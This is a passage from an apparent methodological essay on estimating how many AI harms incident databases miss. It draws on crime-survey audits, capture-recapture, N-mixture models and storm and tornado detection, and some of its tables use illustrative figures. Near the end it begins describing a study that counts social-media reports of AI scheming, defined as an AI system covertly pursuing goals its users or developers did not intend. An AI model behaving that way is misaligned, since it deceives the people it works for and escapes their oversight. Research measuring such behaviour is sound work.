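Each estimate has its own likelihood, with a variance that depends on the sample size. The Ohio infection estimate is based on the equivalent of only about seven positive tests. Many people also declined to take part, with response rates of 23.4% in Indiana and 18.5% in Ohio. The researchers left out two later rounds in Indiana because fewer than 8% of people responded. They also left out a Connecticut survey with a response rate of 7.8%.

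By May 1, 2020, Indiana had 18,630 confirmed cases and an estimated 274,000 infections, or 14.7 infections per confirmed case (95% interval 12.4 to 17.6). By March 7, 2021, the ratio had fallen to 2.3 (1.9 to 2.8). Between those dates, confirmed cases grew about 35-fold, while infections grew between five- and sixfold.

In both Indiana and Ohio, the share of infections confirmed by a test was roughly proportional to the square root of the number of tests per person. The researchers used this relationship to estimate infections in states without usable surveys. They estimated that 65 million people nationwide had been infected by March 2021 and that about 60% of infections had gone unreported.

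The random samples from each state came from a single period, so they could determine the level of infections but not the trend. The model relied largely on deaths for the trend and assumed that each state's fatality rate stayed constant. If better treatment lowered the fatality rate, the model would tend to underestimate later infections. It also used reported COVID-19 deaths, but in some states the number of deaths above normal was more than 50% higher than the reported number.

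The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a different method and estimated 83 million infections by the end of 2020, compared with 50 million from the model. It scaled up confirmed cases using data on how often people with symptoms sought care and got tested. Irons and Raftery point out that those data were limited and that confirmed cases are not a random sample.

### Crime surveys and police audits

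Statistical agencies have long used repeated surveys to measure how much crime the police never hear about. Interviewers for the US National Crime Victimization Survey normally speak to about 240,000 people a year, asking about crimes in the previous six months and whether the police learned of each one. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) gives a rate of 23.3 violent crimes per 1,000 people aged 12 or older, of which 11.2, or 48%, were reported to the police. That share was not significantly different from 45% the year before.

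The average reporting rate was stable, but the share of robberies reported rose from 42% to 73% and the share of rapes and sexual assaults reported fell from 46% to 24%. Both changes were statistically significant, although the 2024 figures came from about half the usual sample. A single reporting rate for all AI harms could similarly hide opposite changes in the reporting of scams and sexual deepfakes.

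Crimes that victims report may still be missing from police records. In England and Wales, the police inspectorate HMICFRS audits this step. Its auditors take a random sample of calls and other reports from the public, decide which ones describe a crime under the official rules, and check whether the police recorded it. HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?* gives these estimates of the share recorded:

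| Audit period | All crime | Violent crime | Sexual offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 80.5% | 66.9% | 74.2% |
| 2016–20 | 89.7% | 86.8% | 93.6% |
| 2021–22 | 92.9% | 90.0% | 96.2% |
| 2023–25 | 94.8% | 93.6% | 95.9% |

The auditors also look for wrong inclusions, the f_t in the model. From 2021 to 2025 they found that 379 of 16,257 recorded crimes, or 2.3%, should not have been recorded. With both figures, they could correct the police count of 5,309,536 crimes for the year to March 2025. Removing 2.3% leaves about 5.19 million valid records. Dividing by 0.948 gives 5.47 million crimes that the police should have recorded, so about 285,000 were missing.

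The audits help explain why police records and the Crime Survey for England and Wales began to show different trends. The Office for National Statistics' *Exploring diverging trends between the Crime Survey for England and Wales* (2024) compares similar types of crime in the two sources and includes only survey incidents that respondents said the police knew about. Both series fell between 2003 and 2014. The survey series generally kept falling and was 65% below its 2003 level by the year to March 2024, but the police series rose between 2015 and 2019.

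ONS attributes the divergence mainly to better police recording, especially of violence. If violence and victims' willingness to report it had stayed constant, the improvement in recording from 66.9% to 90.0% would have raised recorded violence by 35%. When ONS removed violent crimes from both series, the trends were similar. In the decade to 2013, by contrast, police counts had fallen relative to the survey, which suggests that officers were gradually following the recording rules less closely.

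The survey also misses crimes. In the year to March 2024, the police recorded 2.64 times as much violence as respondents said had come to police attention. The survey excludes children under 16, and including them would lower the ratio to about 2.0. It also caps the repeat incidents it counts per victim, because a few people with very many incidents would make the yearly totals erratic. Without the cap, the estimate for violence rises from 1.1 million to 2.0 million incidents. These omissions make the survey a poor measure of the level of violence, but they do not distort the trend if the survey misses the same share of violence each year.

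Some criminologists argue that the survey has always underestimated violence, partly because it leaves out vulnerable groups, and that its falling trend is uncertain. Declining participation adds to the doubt. ONS gives a provisional response rate of 48% for the year to March 2026, much lower than in the past, although its quality review found little effect on reliability. In the United States, the response rate fell from almost 90% in 1993 to about 49% in 2024. *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* (Lohr, 2025) notes that the published confidence intervals do not include nonresponse bias.

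Suppose that 2% of people are victims of crime, and that 40% of victims and 50% of everyone else answer a survey. Victims will make up 1.6% of respondents. If victims later become as likely to answer as everyone else, the survey's estimate will rise to 2%, an apparent increase of 25% with no change in crime.

A survey's estimates can also change abruptly. *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) shows that the US survey's rate of serious violent crime rose from 5.6 per 1,000 people in 2021 to 9.8 in 2022, while the rate based on police data rose only from 3.8 to 4.0. A change in victims' reporting does not explain the difference, because the survey's rate of crimes reported to the police also rose, from 2.9 to 4.7. An analyst who used this survey as a benchmark would conclude that the share of violent crime that appears in police data had fallen sharply in a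 year, though an error in either source might be the cause.

### Why a trend needs two audits

A single audit measures the reporting rate at only one time. If an audit found that the AIID recorded 10% of events in 2024, the rate for 2025 would still be unknown, so the rise from 233 to 362 incidents could mean that harm increased or decreased.

Now suppose a second audit finds a reporting rate of 15% for 2025. The growth in true events is the growth in recorded incidents divided by the growth in the reporting rate:

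(362 / 233) / (0.15 / 0.10) = 1.55 / 1.5 = 1.04

True harm has risen by about 4%, before allowing for errors in the audits. With small audits, those errors are large. Suppose each audit checks n events and finds exactly 10% and 15% of them in the database. The log of the growth in harm then has a variance of approximately

0.9 / (0.10n) + 0.85 / (0.15n) + 1/233 + 1/362

The first two terms come from the audits and the last two from Poisson variation in the recorded counts.

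| Events checked in each audit | 95% interval for the change in harm |
|---|---|
| 200 | −41% to +81% |
| 1,000 | −22% to +38% |
| 5,000 | −15% to +26% |
| Unlimited | −12% to +22% |

Even perfect audits could not show whether harm rose or fell between these two years, but they would rule out the 55% rise that the recorded counts suggest.

Audits can be wrong about the reporting rate and still give the right trend in harm. Suppose the auditors find only prominent events, so that both audits overstate the reporting rate by a factor of two. The true rates are then 5% and 7.5%, and the true number of events is twice the estimate in both years, but the increase is still 4%.

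Changing the method between audits removes this advantage. Suppose the reporting rate appears to rise from 10% to 15%, but the real rate rose only to 12% and a narrower definition of an event accounts for the rest. Harm then rose by 29%, not the 4% that the apparent rates imply. The police audits had this problem in 2023, when the Home Office changed how officers should record stalking, harassment and controlling behaviour. If a victim reports one of these along with another crime by the same person, officers now usually record only one crime. HMICFRS could not directly compare its violent crime figures from before and after the change, although it believes that most of the improvement was real.

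In a state-space model, audits also improve the estimates for the years between them. Suppose the log of the reporting rate follows a random walk with a standard deviation of 0.3 a year, and a very large audit determines the rate for 2024. The 95% interval for 2026 then runs from the central estimate divided by 2.3 to the central estimate multiplied by 2.3, and for 2028 the factor is 3.2. A second large audit in 2028 would determine the rate for that year and reduce the factor for 2026 to 1.8.

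### Possible anchors for AI harms

Population surveys would suit common harms such as AI-enabled scams. If 1% of adults fall victim each year, a survey of 10,000 people will find about 100 victims, enough to estimate the total to within about 20%. Two such surveys in different years could detect a change of about a third in that total. For a harm that affects one person in 100,000, the same survey would probably find no victims.

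When a harm is common enough to survey, the incident database may add little to the estimate of its trend. In a country with 50 million adults, a harm that affects 1% of adults each year has 500,000 victims a year. If the database holds 50 of these cases, its reporting rate is 0.01%, and small changes in press coverage could easily double the count, so the survey alone would be a better guide. An anchor is most useful for harms that are too rare to survey every year but common enough for an occasional large study.

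The fraud questions in the Crime Survey for England and Wales could be a starting point. The series begins in the year to March 2017, and ONS estimates 4.5 million fraud incidents for the year to June 2026, up 11% from the year before. It covers all fraud, so it cannot show how many scams used AI. Police records would be a weak substitute, because victims reported only 12% of fraud and computer misuse incidents to the police or to Action Fraud, the national reporting centre, in the year to March 2024.

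A survey that asked people whether a scammer used AI would also have the attribution problem, because awareness of voice cloning changes over time. Interviewers could instead ask what happened, for example whether the caller sounded like a relative who later denied making the call. The answers would depend less on what people know about AI, but the survey would miss victims who never discovered the deception.

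Surveys about sexual deepfakes would also have to protect respondents' privacy. In the Crime Survey for the year to March 2023, the section that people complete themselves gave a figure of 491,000 victims of domestic abuse involving force, while questions asked by an interviewer gave a figure of 72,000 victims of domestic violence. A survey that switched from interviewers to private answers could therefore show a large false increase in deepfake abuse. Even private answers would miss people who don't know that a deepfake of them exists.

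It is hard to keep survey questions the same over time. For example, ONS introduced new questions on sexual victimisation for the year to March 2026, so the results are not comparable with earlier ones. Its estimate of the share of people who had experienced domestic abuse rose from 7.8% to 9.6% that year. ONS thinks that questionnaire changes probably affected the size of the increase but that some of it was real.

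A survey can change its questions and keep its results comparable over time by running the old and new questionnaires together for a period, as the US survey did in 2024. A random half of the sample received the old questionnaire and the other half received the new one. Tapp and Coen used only the old version to compare 2024 with 2023, which made the 2024 estimates less precise because they came from half the sample. Comparing the two halves can show how much the new questions change the results. A survey of AI harms will probably need such overlaps often, since the technology and the words people use for it change quickly.

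For harms in chatbot conversations, companies could let independent reviewers examine random samples of logs. Estimates by Mengesha and colleagues for suicide and self-harm illustrate how to calculate the change in the reporting rate. By these estimates, conversations in which a chatbot responded badly rose by two thirds from 2024 to 2025. Matching AIID records rose from two to twelve, so the number of records per such conversation rose by a factor of 3.6. With counts this small, chance variation alone makes anything from a slight fall to a 16-fold rise in that ratio plausible.

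Independent log reviews could replace OpenAI's own measurements in that calculation if they used the same definition of a bad response each year. If the definition had to change, reviewers could apply the new one to a stored sample of older conversations. The reviews would still measure only what chatbots wrote, so they wouldn't show whether anyone came to harm afterwards.

Hospital and court records could support audits like those of the police. An auditor could draw a random sample of hospital safety reports or court filings, identify those that describe an AI harm, and check how many are in the AIID. If the database holds 1% of them, the auditor would need about 4,000 AI harm cases to find 40 matches, and the 95% interval for that share would still run from roughly 0.7% to 1.4%.

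The result would apply only to harms that reach a hospital report or a court. The police audits have the same limit, since they begin with crimes that someone reported. A court audit would probably overstate the reporting rate for all AI harms, because lawsuits attract journalists and create public documents. A constant overstatement would not affect the trend, but the overstatement may change over time. If more victims of minor AI failures begin to sue, the sample will contain more cases that no newspaper covers. The measured reporting rate could then fall even if the database was as likely as before to record any given kind of harm.

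## Estimating missed incidents from overlapping databases

An audit needs a new sample of events. Comparing two existing databases takes less work, and can be done with *capture-recapture*, a method ecologists use to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about half the population. With AI harms, each database is a batch, and an incident that appears in both corresponds to a marked fish caught again.

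Suppose database A has 300 incidents for a year, database B has 240, and 120 are in both. A holds half of B's incidents. If A also holds half of all other events, its 300 incidents are half of a total of 600. For lists of n₁ and n₂ incidents that share m, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

The two databases together hold 420 different incidents (300 + 240 − 120), so the estimated total of 600 implies that 180 are in neither. Allowing for chance variation, the 95% interval for the total is about 540 to 660.

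With two overlapping databases, A and B, a state-space model can use three counts per period instead of one: incidents only in A, only in B, and in both. If μ is the expected number of events and p_A and p_B are the two reporting rates, Poisson thinning gives these counts the means μp_A(1 − p_B), μ(1 − p_A)p_B and μp_Ap_B. The three counts can determine the three unknowns, which a single count cannot, but only under four assumptions: both lists cover the same fixed set of events, the analyst matches records correctly, the lists are independent, and every event has the same chance of entering a given list.

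### The same events in both lists

Studies that use several AI databases rarely start with comparable lists. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) found 600 incidents affecting workers in AIM and 57 in the AIID. The AIM search covered the United States from January 2023 to August 2024, while the AIID set came from records of all years. AIM also marked 35% of its 600 incidents, or about 210, as future threats. These could not have matches in the AIID set because Ledford excluded speculative harms from it. Keeping them would lengthen the AIM list by 54% without adding to the overlap, which would raise the estimated total by 54%.

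Late records widen the interval but don't necessarily bias the estimate. If A so far contains only half of the incidents it will eventually hold, its count and its overlap with B both halve, so the estimate stays at 600. If famous cases are added first, however, the overlap falls by less than half, because B is likely to have those cases too, and the estimate is too low.

### Matching the records

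If the analyst overlooks a quarter of the 120 true matches, the overlap falls to 90 and the estimate rises to 800. Thirty false matches would instead raise the overlap to 150 and lower the estimate to 480. Duplicates within a list also raise the estimate, because they lengthen the list without adding real matches.

Software can help match records across databases. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes a retrieval method for a similar task, linking newly submitted reports to existing AIID incidents. In the largest matching attempt so far, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues combined the AIID, AIM and the AIAAIC repository. They first joined records that shared an article or an AIID number. They then grouped records with similar text and dates within 45 days of each other, and used a language model to judge which ones described the same incident.

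That procedure suits their purpose, compiling a list of incidents, better than it would suit capture-recapture. The model is instructed to keep records separate when in doubt, because a wrong merge would erase an incident. In capture-recapture, the resulting missed matches would raise the estimated total. The 45-day window could also miss matches, because AIM dates a record by when the news appeared, which for a lawsuit may be a year after the injury date in the AIID.

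Allmendinger and colleagues ended with 9,001 incidents, 2,872 of them from the AIID and AIAAIC and another 6,129 from AIM. These totals count each incident once, so they don't reveal how many of the 2,872 were also in AIM. Subtracting 6,129 from AIM's full size would not give the overlap either, because the team also removed AIM records that described no actual AI harm and merged duplicates. The missing number matters a great deal:

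| Incidents among the 2,872 that are also in AIM (invented) | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 500 | 38,077 |
| 1,000 | 20,474 |
| 2,000 | 11,673 |

Nobody appears to have published this overlap or a capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents. Anyone with the grouped records could calculate both, but the estimate would still depend on the other two assumptions, which are harder to satisfy.

### Databases that read the same news

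Independence means that an event in A is no more likely than any other to be in B. Let θ be the odds that B records an event that A has recorded, divided by the odds that B records one that A has missed. In the example, 180 incidents are only in A, 120 only in B and 120 in both, so the number in neither is

θ × 180 × 120 / 120 = 180θ

If the lists are independent, θ is 1 and the total is 600. If θ is 3, the total is 960. The three observed counts are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to estimate θ.

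For AI databases, θ is probably well above 1. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AIID and AIM draw on many of the same sources and share the same blind spots. The AIID and AIAAIC both rely mainly on news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights*. AIAAIC had also submitted 25 of the AIID's 657 incidents when Agarwal and Nene examined them in May 2024. AIAAIC itself then held 905 incidents. If 200 incidents were in both databases, an invented figure, the estimated total would be 2,973. Without AIAAIC's 25 submissions, the AIID would have held 632 incidents, the overlap would have been 175, and the estimate would have been 3,268.

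Databases can also depend on each other without copying, because some events are easier to find. Suppose there are 10,000 events, of which 2,000 are prominent and 8,000 are obscure. Each prominent event has a 70% chance of entering each database, and each obscure event has a 10% chance. Within each group, the databases are independent. Each database then holds 2,200 incidents and they share 1,060, which gives an estimate of 4,566, less than half the true number.

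An analyst who could tell prominent incidents from obscure ones would get the right answer by estimating each group separately. The databases each list 1,400 prominent incidents and share 980 of them, which gives a total of 2,000. They each list 800 obscure incidents and share 80, which gives a total of 8,000. Splitting incidents by country, language or type of harm may therefore remove part of the bias. The estimate also stays unbiased if incidents have unequal chances of being recorded in only one of the lists. A random audit works as the other list because its sample doesn't over-represent the events that journalists favour. Two databases that over-represent opposite kinds of incidents, such as one that covers English news and one that covers everything else, would share too few incidents and give too high a total.

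No way of splitting the data accounts for events that can't enter either list. Adding 50,000 private harms that journalists never hear about would leave every number in the example unchanged. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues counted twelve self-harm records in the AIID, but only six concerned individual people, and the rest were safety tests or general accounts. AIM had three individual cases. If all three were also in the AIID, the estimated total would be six, and if only one was, it would be 18. Most of the estimated 4 million conversations with a bad response probably injured no one, but the overlap between news databases can't be used to estimate how many did.

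Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, decline to estimate how many incidents their sources missed. They collected 602 candidate records of AI agent failures and vulnerabilities from 17 kinds of sources and merged 115 duplicates. They argue that the duplicates cannot be used to estimate how many events nobody disclosed or found, because the sources overlap and are not random samples.

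### Overlaps from year to year

Estimating a trend requires less than estimating a total. AIAAIC had 575 incidents in March 2023, according to *AI for All* (2024), and 905 in May 2024, a rise of 57%. The AIID grew by 19%, from 551 in July 2023 to 657 in May 2024. The periods differ, but the databases clearly don't grow at the same rate. Capture-recapture can allow for this, because a change in either database's reporting rate affects the overlap between them as well as the number of incidents that database lists. For each year, the share of B's incidents that are also in A, m / n₂, estimates A's reporting rate.

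Dependence need not spoil the trend if it stays the same. Let c be the actual overlap divided by the overlap that independent lists would have. The estimated total is then the true total divided by c, so a constant c cancels when the analyst compares two years. If c changes, the estimated trend changes with it. In this example, true events rise by 20%, each database records 30% of them in both years, and by the second year both databases have come to rely on the same few news services:

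| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True events | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Incidents in each database | 300 | 360 |
| Overlap if independent | 90 | 108 |
| Actual overlap | 90 | 180 |
| Estimated reporting rate | 30% | 50% |
| Estimated events | 1,000 | 720 |

Reporting was constant and harm rose, so the 20% growth in recorded counts was the correct estimate of the trend. The analyst would instead conclude that reporting improved and harm fell by 28%.

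Better matching has the same effect. If software finds 75% of the true matches one year and 90% the next, the estimated total falls by 17% with no change in events. The analyst can avoid this by rerunning the matching on every year whenever the procedure improves. Dependence between the databases has no similar remedy, and it may change as editors adopt automated searches or begin to check one another's databases.

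A large rise in reporting can make it impossible for c to stay constant. The overlap cannot exceed the size of either list, so c cannot exceed 1 divided by the higher reporting rate. Databases that each record 30% of events can have a c of 3, but if they improve to 50%, c can be at most 2. Even with independent lists of the sizes in the table, chance alone would make the estimated change in harm uncertain by about 20% in either direction.

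### A third list

With three databases, an event can follow eight patterns, such as being in A and B but not C. Analysts can count the events in seven of these patterns but must estimate the number in the eighth, those missing from all three databases. A *log-linear model* describes the log of the expected count for each pattern as a sum of terms: an overall level, one term for each database, one for the dependence within each pair of databases, and one for any dependence among all three that the pairs don't explain. Seven counts can't determine all eight terms, so analysts usually set the three-way term to zero.

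Write n₁₁₀ for the number of incidents in A and B but not C, and so on. The estimated number of missing events is then

n₁₁₁ × n₁₀₀ × n₀₁₀ × n₀₀₁ / (n₁₁₀ × n₁₀₁ × n₀₁₁)

If a third database has the same chances as the first two of recording the 2,000 prominent and 8,000 obscure incidents in the earlier example, then on average 694 incidents are in all three databases, 366 are in each pair but not the third, and 774 are in each database alone. The formula gives 6,564 missing incidents. Adding the 4,114 recorded ones gives a total of 10,678, which is far closer to the true total of 10,000 than the 4,566 estimated from two databases.

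The method succeeds in this example because the three-way term happens to be small. If the true number of missing events were twice what the formula gives, the total would be about 17,200, and if it were half, about 7,400, with the same seven observed counts in either case. The third list lets the analyst estimate dependence between pairs of lists, but one assumption still can't be checked against the counts, and the estimate still excludes events that had no chance of being recorded.

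The AIID, AIM and AIAAIC are a weak combination for estimating missed incidents because all three rely on news. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) pooled the AIID and AIAAIC but left out AIM because it collects cases automatically and defines an incident more broadly. A list from a different kind of source, such as the database of AI litigation that Paeth and colleagues mention, would add more, although reporters also cover lawsuits.

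### Incidents in securities filings

Companies listed on US stock markets must report important risks and events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so their filings are a possible source that doesn't depend on journalists. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, started from 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026 and matched 307 of them to 21 listed companies. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after the incident:

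| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The specific incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about a similar technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The 95% interval for specific disclosure is 0.4% to 3.3%. To check for missed disclosures, the researchers read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents without disclosure and found none. This result is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 7%, or about 20 overlooked disclosures across 300 incidents, compared with the seven they found.

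The 4/307 figure is the share of already public incidents, recorded in the AIID, that companies disclosed, not the share of all their AI incidents. The record also had to name an organisation that the researchers could link to a US-listed company. This excluded 398 incidents that named only individuals or generic actors, 400 with organisations they could not identify confidently, and 243 at private companies. Suppose the 21 companies really had 3,070 incidents, of which the AIID recorded 307. The study would find 4/307 whether the companies disclosed none of the other 2,763 incidents, for a true disclosure rate of 0.13%, or 50 of them, for a true rate of 1.8%.

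Chincholikar and Chawla say that their design cannot determine the direction of this bias, but the disclosed cases suggest one. Most involved large losses or legal proceedings, such as Zillow's charge of about $304 million for closing its algorithmic home-buying business. Such events also make news, so disclosure is probably rarer among incidents that never became public.

In capture-recapture terms, 4/307 is m / n₁, an estimate of the filings' reporting rate. The AIID's reporting rate would be m / n₂, where n₂ is the number of incidents that the filings describe, including any that the AIID missed. The study did not look for those missed incidents, but the corpus by Allmendinger and colleagues could be a starting point, because it labels passages in which a company describes an AI harm that it experienced. If a search found ten incidents in the filings, including the four in the AIID, the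 estimated total for these companies would be 307 × 10 / 4, or about 770. With so few cases, the 95% interval would run from roughly 440 to 1,800, and the estimate would mainly cover harms that cost companies money.

### Repeated counts without matching

*N-mixture models* don't require matching. Ecologists use them when observers count unmarked animals at many sites and visit each site several times. The number of animals at site i follows N_i ~ Poisson(μ), and each visit gives a count y ~ Binomial(N_i, p), where p is the probability of detecting each animal. Across sites, the average count is μp and the covariance between counts from two visits to the same site is μp², so dividing the covariance by the average gives p.

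For AI harms, the sites could be countries of similar size, with two teams separately counting a month's incidents in each. If the average count is 20 and the covariance between the teams' counts is 4, the model gives a detection rate of 20% and an average of 100 incidents per country. But if incidents cluster, so that their variance across countries is twice the mean, an average of 200 incidents per country and a detection rate of 10% would produce the same average count and covariance. Only the variance of the counts would differ, at 22 instead of 20, and it would take several hundred counts to detect that. The model also overestimates detection and underestimates the number of incidents if both teams find a larger share of incidents in countries with many journalists, because this too makes their counts vary together.

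Barker and colleagues (2018), in *On the Reliability of N-mixture Models for Count Data*, argue that counting animals without marking them loses critical information. They show that plausible models in which population size is not identifiable, or isn't a parameter, can produce data practically indistinguishable from those of an N-mixture model. They conclude that these counts reliably give only relative abundance, even when detection is constant after adjusting for measured influences. Researchers who want the actual number should collect separate data on detection.

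Kéry (2018) responded to such doubts in *Identifiability in N-mixture Models*, which tested the models on 137 sets of bird data. Models that assumed Poisson populations had almost no identifiability problems, and their estimates closely resembled those from models that used more detailed detection records. Negative binomial versions had problems in a quarter of the datasets, and a standard model-selection criterion often ranked them higher. The test suggests that the data usually determine a single best estimate under a given model, but it does not settle Barker's objection that a different model might fit equally well. AI incident data suit these models less well than bird surveys do, because harms cluster and the detection rate changes over time. Even relative numbers would therefore need outside data on how hard people were looking.

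## Adjusting trends with data on attention and effort

Even without an audit, an analyst may have data on how hard people were looking for AI harms. Search interest and staff hours are examples of effort proxies, and the simplest adjustment divides the recorded count by one of them. Between two periods, let H be the factor by which true events grow, R the factor for the reporting rate and X the factor for the proxy. The recorded count grows by H × R, so the adjusted count grows by

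H × R / X

This equals H only if the proxy grows by the same factor as the reporting rate. A valid proxy therefore has to move with the reporting rate, must not respond to the harm itself, and must keep the same link to reporting throughout the series. Some invented cases show the size and direction of the error when a proxy fails:

| Problem | True events | Reporting rate | Proxy | Estimated change in events |
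|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy grows faster than reporting | ×1 | ×1.4 | ×2 | −30% |
| Proxy misses some of the growth in reporting | ×1 | ×2 | ×1.4 | +43% |
| Rising harm drives the proxy up | ×2 | ×1 | ×1.5 | +33% |
| Falling harm drives the proxy down | ×0.5 | ×1 | ×0.75 | −33% |
| Each unit of effort starts to find twice as much | ×1 | ×2 | ×1 | +100% |

Adjusting for staff hours could easily produce the first error. A database's first editor enters the obvious cases and a second spends more time on obscure ones, so doubling the hours less than doubles the records. The second error arises when the proxy covers only part of the effort, as when an analyst counts editors' hours but journalists are also writing more about AI failures.

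A state-space model can estimate the strength of the link between reporting and the proxy, the coefficient β, instead of assuming that the two are proportional. This works only if the proxy sometimes moves independently of harm. If both climb steadily for five years, the model may attribute some of the growth in harm to reporting and overestimate β. Measurement error in the proxy biases β downward. In a simple regression, if half of the variation in the measured proxy is noise, the estimated β is about half its true size. A real doubling of the reporting rate would then leave a false 41% rise in harm after the adjustment.

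The estimates in the third and fourth rows of the table are too close to no change, for the same reason. This is a concern for Google Trends data, which researchers have used to adjust counts of deepfake incidents. If attention grows by a larger factor than harm does, the adjusted count can even fall while harm rises.

The adjustment can still work when harm itself drives attention. Suppose harms double from one year to the next, and journalists respond by finding twice as large a share of them. The recorded count quadruples. If search interest also doubles, dividing the count by it correctly shows that harm doubled. The error comes from attention that harm creates without making reporting more complete.

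In the last row, a database automates its searches. Its staff work the same hours but find twice as many cases per hour, and the analyst wrongly concludes that harm has doubled. If journalists instead lost interest in AI failures while the public kept searching for them, the analyst would underestimate the trend in harm.

### Storms that no ship met

Climate scientists faced this problem with Atlantic storms. Before satellites, people recorded a storm mainly if it reached land or a ship ran into it. The number of recorded storms has risen since the late 19th century, but detection has also improved.

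Vecchi and Knutson, in *On Estimates of Historical North Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Activity* (2008), estimated how many storms observers missed between 1878 and 1965. They laid satellite-era storm tracks over ship positions from those years and worked out which storms the ships would have missed. *Is the number of North Atlantic tropical cyclones significantly underestimated* applies a similar idea to ship observations from 1900 to 1965, using storm tracks from 1976 to 2005. It defines the probability of detection as the probability that ships would have measured winds of at least 18 metres per second if the modern storm had occurred then.

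With Vecchi and Knutson's main adjustment, the number of tropical storms rose only weakly between 1878 and 2006, and not statistically significantly. Starting in 1900 instead gave a significant rise of about 4.2 storms per century, partly because there were few storms between 1910 and 1930. In their follow-up on hurricanes, the strongest of these storms, the unadjusted count rose significantly from 1878 to 2008, but after adjustment the trend was slightly negative and not significant.

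Researchers disputed the size of the correction from the start. Mongabay's *Historical records of Atlantic hurricanes are accurate says study* (2007) describes a rival estimate that the record missed at most about one tropical storm a year on average, as far back as 1870. Some earlier researchers had estimated the total number of storms by dividing the number of landfalls by the percentage of storms that reach land, which they assumed was constant. But storm tracks can shift, so a decade in which more storms stayed at sea would look like a decade with fewer storms.

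Ship traffic is also only one part of how observation changed. Modern instruments detect very short-lived storms that earlier observers would probably have missed or not classified as storms. Adjusting for ship traffic does not remove this source of growth, so the adjusted trend may still be too high.

An analyst who adds an estimated number of missed storms to each early year can make the opposite error. Suppose there are ten storms a year today and the ships of 1900 would have missed two of them. Adding two storms to the 1900 count assumes that 1900 also had about ten. If it really had five, the ships would have missed only one, so the correction would be twice as large as it should be and would make a real increase look smaller. Dividing the recorded count by the 80% detection rate avoids this assumption, but the result is noisy when counts are small.

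### Why ship tracks are a better proxy than news volume

Ship tracks come close to meeting all three conditions. A ship has to be near a storm to record it, so the researchers can calculate the detection rate from geography and wind speeds instead of inferring it from the storm counts. Shipping depends mostly on trade and war, not on how many storms form. A wind of 18 metres per second was also as strong in 1900 as it is now. However, captains who received storm warnings could steer away, which would make a later ship less likely to meet a storm than an earlier one on the same route.

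The number of news articles about AI meets each condition less well. It can grow without better reporting of harms, since an article about a company's share price doesn't help uncover a biased hiring tool. AI harms also generate articles. The link between the number of articles and the reporting of harms also changes, because ten articles by a reporter who investigates AI failures may reveal more cases than a hundred rewritten press releases.

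The storm researchers also had a nearly complete modern record to test the old ships' coverage against, because satellites detect almost every storm, including those far from any ship. No similarly complete record exists for AI harms.

A weaker version of the same test is possible for an incident database. An analyst could take the incidents that the AIID recorded for 2025 and check what share it would have found with its 2022 contributors, news sources and search terms. If the share were 60%, and the 2025 incidents were typical of earlier ones, the capture probability in 2022 would be about 60% of its 2025 level. The test would require good records of who was searching where in 2022. It would also miss any change in what newspapers chose to publish, because the sample would contain only incidents that made the news in 2025.

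### Tornadoes and population

Tornado records have gaps in space as well as time, because a tornado over empty farmland may have no witnesses. Potvin, Broyles and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling Framework for Correcting Reporting Bias*, estimated how many tornadoes the official record for the central United States missed between 1975 and 2016. Their model gives each area an expected number of tornadoes and a reporting rate that depends on population density. They tested about ten explanatory variables, including road density and distance to the nearest city, and population density worked best.

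The model estimates that observers reported about 45% of the tornadoes, so the true number was more than twice the recorded one. The estimated reporting rate was above 90% within 5 km of a city of more than 100,000 people, but below 70% at 20 to 25 km away.

Potvin, Broyles and colleagues (2018) had warned in a conference abstract that earlier studies of this kind may have suffered from a serious non-uniqueness problem, which their method addresses. AI counts have the same problem. The 2019 model explains 73% of the variation in reported counts between areas 50 km across, but a good fit to reported counts cannot confirm the 45%. The estimate is more believable because very few tornadoes near a large city can go unseen, so counts there can calibrate the estimate for everywhere else, provided the model describes how the underlying risk of tornadoes varies by location.

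*Population Influences on Tornado Reports in the United States* used an earlier hierarchical model. It found that reports of strong tornadoes depended less on population than reports of weak ones around Atlanta, Champaign and Des Moines, as the researchers expected, but depended more on it elsewhere. This may be partly because meteorologists judge a tornado's strength largely from damage, so a powerful tornado that crosses an empty field may be recorded as weak.

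*Improving Estimates of U.S. Tornado Frequency* (2022) extends the approach to this second bias, correcting data from 1975 to 2018 both for unreported tornadoes and for underestimates of strength, width or track length. AI incident data may need the same two corrections, because investigators can establish how serious a harm was only if someone kept the evidence.

These studies correct the geographic distribution of tornadoes more than the trend over time. Population density changes slowly, but since the 1990s storm chasers, mobile internet and satellite navigation have made it easier to report a tornado from a remote place. Suppose 100 tornadoes hit a rural area every year and the reporting rate rises from 30% to 60%. A model that assumes a constant rate of 45% would estimate 67 tornadoes at the start and 133 at the end, a false doubling. Potvin's team listed modeling changes in the reporting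 rate over time as future work.

Population would also be a poor proxy for the reporting of AI harms. Tornadoes form whether or not anyone lives nearby, but a country with more people has more potential victims of AI as well as more witnesses.

### Counting incidents on X

The clearest attempt to compare AI incidents with a measure of attention is *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank. The study covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. The researchers searched the social network X for posts in which users shared evidence of *scheming*, defined as an AI system covertly pursuing goals its users or developers did not intend. They also counted related behaviour that was only covert or only unintended.

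They narrowed the posts down in stages:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts with an AI term, a term for scheming or alarm, and an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap language model flagged as possible reports | 183,420 |
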